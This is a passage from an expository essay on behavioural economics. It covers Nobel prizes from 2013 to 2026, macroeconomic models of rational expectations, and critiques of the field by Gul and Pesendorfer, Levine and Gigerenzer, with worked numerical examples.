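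The 2013 prize was divided even more evenly. Fama had shown that share prices are very hard to predict over days or weeks, and Shiller had shown that they are partly predictable over several years. Hansen had developed a statistical method for testing rational theories of asset prices. These theories imply that investors' returns, weighted by how much they need the money at the time, average out to a known number. Hansen's method finds the parameter values that bring the average closest to that number, then tests whether the remaining error is too large to be due to chance. The Academy's *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2013* (2013) reported that modified rational theories go a long way towards explaining asset prices, described behavioural finance as another approach, and concluded that current understanding relies on both.

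Thaler's 2017 citation was the first of these to name behavioural economics. The Academy's *Press release* (2017) grouped his work under limited rationality, social preferences and lack of self-control. It also described his finding that customers' sense of fairness may stop firms from raising prices when demand surges, but not when costs rise.

### The 2026 prize

Macroeconomics, the study of whole economies, had moved in the opposite direction. Before the 1970s, its models often assumed that people make systematic mistakes when they forecast inflation, as the historian of economics Cherrier (2026) explains in *On the microeconomic foundations of macro stabilisation*. A new generation of economists then assumed rational expectations instead, meaning forecasts with no systematic error. They argued that older models were unreliable guides to policy because people change their behaviour when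 policy changes.

Hall and Woodford kept the rational expectations but used them to show how governments and central banks could still reduce booms and slumps. In Hall's 1978 model, people base their spending on what they expect to earn over the long run, so

spending next year = spending this year + response to news.

A pay rise that someone has known about for months should not change their spending when it arrives, because they have already adjusted. Hall and Frederic Mishkin estimated in 1982 that about 80% of households behave this way, according to Cherrier. John Campbell and Gregory Mankiw (1989) found less support for this prediction. Using data on the whole American economy, they estimated that about half of all income goes to people who spend what they currently earn. Some of those people may do so because they cannot borrow, rather than because they are short-sighted.

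Woodford won the 2026 prize for a 2003 book that combined forward-looking households with firms that change their prices only occasionally. Xinhua's *What pay raises, ice cream prices reveal about 2026 Nobel Prize* (2026) describes an ice cream seller who sets prices for a whole season because new menus cost money. The seller has to think about future costs, and if demand falls during the season, the shop sells less and may cut jobs. The Academy's *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2026* (2026) called forward-looking decisions a central component of these models, which central banks around the world now use.

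The rational version has a known flaw. In its simplest form,

spending now = expected spending next quarter − s × real interest rate,

where s measures how strongly spending responds to interest rates. Each quarter's spending depends on the next, so a promise to cut interest rates for one quarter in five years' time raises spending today as much as an equal cut today. Hardly anyone plans like that. Xavier Gabaix (2020) multiplied expected future spending by a number M below 1 to represent limited attention. With M at 0.85, the distant promise has only 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, of the effect of an immediate cut. Woodford himself proposed a version in 2019 in which people plan only a limited distance ahead, and he is one of the economists behind the theory of noisy perception. The 2026 prize confirms how much policy rests on optimising models, but one of its winners has spent years making the people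 in them less rational.

### Courses, journals and textbooks

In the 1980s Thaler needed a column that presented anomalies as curiosities to get economists to read about them. From 1994 the Russell Sage Foundation, an American research charity, ran summer schools that trained doctoral students in behavioural economics. The American Economic Association elected Thaler its president for 2015 and Shiller for 2016. The association's classification of research topics now has separate behavioural headings under microeconomics, macroeconomics and finance.

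Counting the papers under those headings would understate the field's influence, because a study of pensions or health insurance may include present bias without being labelled behavioural. Similarly, Gabaix's model is both behavioural and ordinary macroeconomics.

Thaler and Imas said in their 2025 talk that behavioural economics was mainstream in departments and journals but underrepresented in the core textbooks, according to the summary by Markus' Academy. They mentioned one exception, a textbook by Daron Acemoglu, David Laibson and John List, two of whom are behavioural researchers. Thaler and Imas mainly object that economists teach a theory of how people should choose as if it described how they do. They suggested that Keynes's rule that people spend a fixed fraction of their income is wrong but probably closer to the truth than a model in which people plan their spending over a lifetime.

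The complaint is fair for only some chapters. Supply and demand predicts prices in experimental markets very well, so it makes sense to teach it first. Thaler and Imas also accept expected utility as a benchmark and say that prospect theory could not have existed without it. But a student who learns only expected utility for insurance, or only lifetime planning for pensions, misses the better-supported account of how people behave.

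### Gul and Pesendorfer: choices, not minds

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, theorists at Princeton, object to basing economics on psychology. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), they argue that economic models are only about choices. In their view, a utility function summarises what a person would choose at various prices and incomes, not what happens in the brain, so a brain scan can't refute it. They also argue that economists use "better off" to mean what a person would choose, and so should not act as therapists who tell people what they ought to want. Their argument goes further than Friedman's, which defended unrealistic assumptions but not a definition of welfare.

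Gul and Pesendorfer do take anomalies in choices seriously. In 2001 they published a model of temptation that they derived from axioms about choices between menus:

value of a menu = highest (u + v) on it − highest v on it

Here u is how good an option would be without temptation, and v is how tempting it is. Suppose a salad has u = 10 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 4 and v = 5. A menu with only the salad is worth 10. With both on the menu, the highest u + v is still 10, from the salad, but the highest v is now 5, from the burger, so the menu is worth 10 − 5 = 5. The person orders the salad either way, but resisting the burger takes effort, so they would rather eat somewhere that doesn't serve it.

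In Laibson's model of present bias, by contrast, an option that people know they will refuse does them no harm. Séverine Toussaert (2018) tested the difference by giving people a tedious task and the temptation to read a story instead. Between a quarter and a third preferred not to have access to the story even though they expected to resist it, and nearly all of those who got access anyway did resist. A theory built strictly on choices had predicted this preference, while Laibson's better-known psychological model had not.

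In reply to the essay, Colin Camerer argued that other kinds of evidence can still help economists decide which model to use. In an experiment he published with Eric Johnson and colleagues in 2002, players bargained over three rounds, with less money available in each successive round. To see the sums, players had to open boxes on a screen. A fully rational player reasons backwards from the last round, but some players never opened the box for that round. Their offers alone could not have shown whether they were being fair or just not thinking ahead.

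It is hard to infer people's welfare from their choices when those choices conflict. If someone chooses a safe bet over a long shot but puts a higher price on the long shot, we can't tell which is better for them. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) suggested keeping choice as the standard, but ranking one option above another only if the person never picks the second when both are available. This rule is cautious, but it leaves many disputed cases unresolved, such as whether an employee who sticks with whichever pension default they are given should be saving.

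### Levine: the standard theory does better than its critics think

The game theorist David Levine doesn't object to psychology, but thinks behavioural economists underrate the theory they want to replace. Voting is one of his main examples in *Is Behavioral Economics Doomed?* (2012). People often say that rational voters would stay at home, because one vote hardly ever matters. Levine and Thomas Palfrey (2007) tested what the theory actually predicts.

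In their smallest election, one person faced a team of two. Winners got 105 points each, losers got 5, and a tie gave everyone 55, so a vote that changed the result was worth 50 points. Each player also had a private cost of voting, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 55 points. Let p be the chance that the lone player votes and q the chance for each member of the pair. The lone player's vote matters unless both opponents vote, and a team member's vote matters unless the teammate votes and the opponent doesn't. In equilibrium,

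p = (50/55) × (1 − q²)

q = (50/55) × (1 − q × (1 − p)).

The solution is p = 54% and q = 64%. In the experiment, the lone players voted 53% of the time and the team members 59%, though probably few of them had solved a pair of simultaneous equations. As predicted, turnout also fell in larger electorates and was higher in close contests.

Levine also argues that ultimatum game results are weaker evidence against the standard theory than they seem, because responders lose little money by rejecting offers. If they reject 16% of offers and the rejected offers average $2.50 out of $10, they lose an average of 40 cents per game. The results are consistent with the theory if it allows for errors of that size, but then so is almost any opening offer, and the theory is no longer much use for predicting what proposers do.

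The voting results also departed from the theory in the larger elections, where more people voted than the equilibrium predicted. Levine and Palfrey got a better fit from a model in which players make mistakes, especially when a mistake loses them little. Levine and Drew Fudenberg have also written a model of self-control in which a patient self has to restrain an impulsive one. Levine has a strong case that critics should test what the theory predicts rather than a caricature of it. But once the theory includes mistakes, unselfish motives and divided selves, it is hard to say which side has won the argument.

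### Gigerenzer: biases that aren't

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer accuses behavioural economists of a "bias bias", a tendency to see errors where there are none. The best example is the hot hand, the belief that a basketball player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky found that players did about equally well after runs of hits and runs of misses, and concluded that fans were imagining a pattern.

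Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo (2018) found a subtle error in that test. Three tosses of a fair coin can produce eight sequences, two of which have no toss after a head. In the other six, the shares of tosses after a head that are also heads are 1, ½, 0, 0, 1 and 0, which average 5/12, or 42%, although the coin is fair. So a player who scores equally often after hits and misses in a short series is doing better than chance. After correction, the original data show a hot hand, so researchers had been wrong for three decades to call belief in it a fallacy.

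Gigerenzer also argues that simple rules can beat complicated calculations when information is scarce. In one rule, take-the-best, a person compares two options using only the most reliable clue that separates them. To judge which of two cities is larger, for instance, they might check only whether one of them is the capital. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues, on 20 data sets.

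| Method | Correct on the data used to fit it | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% |

Regression fits the old data better partly because it also fits chance patterns that don't recur. This vindicates simple rules and Simon's view that people can do well without optimising.

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1974 that mental shortcuts are generally useful, so their disagreement with Gigerenzer is about how often the shortcuts fail and what to do about it. Gigerenzer would rather teach people than steer them, for example by giving doctors counts ("9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill") instead of probabilities. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) pooled the experiments on problems like this and found that counts raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%, a big improvement that still left about three-quarters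 of answers wrong.

A rule of thumb that works well in one setting can fail in another, and companies can choose the setting. Judging a concert ticket by the first price on the screen is sensible unless the website leaves out the fees. Professionals can make such mistakes too, as the fund managers did when they sold shares.

### A list without a theory

Other critics say that the field has produced a long list of effects but no theory to connect them. The economist Jason Collins made this argument in *We don't have a hundred biases, we have the wrong model* (2022), comparing the biases to the extra circles that astronomers once added to keep the Earth at the centre of the universe. The danger is that such a long list can explain any result, as when investors are said to overreact to news if share prices later reverse and to underreact if they keep moving the same way.

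Matthew Rabin's answer is to express each psychological idea as one extra parameter in the standard model, such as β for present bias or λ for loss aversion. Anyone can then estimate the parameter in one setting and test it in another. This is good discipline, but estimates from one setting don't always predict behaviour in another. Among Americans, for example, loss aversion was only weakly linked to the endowment effect.

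Thaler and Imas concede part of the complaint. According to the Markus' Academy summary, they said that context clearly affects choices but economists lack a theory of how. They also said that nobody yet understands why some people are more loss-averse than others. They hope that limits on attention and memory will explain many anomalies at once, as noisy perception already does for some choices between gambles. A single formula may not be enough, since even for simple gambles a mixture of expected utility and prospect theory predicted choices better than either alone.
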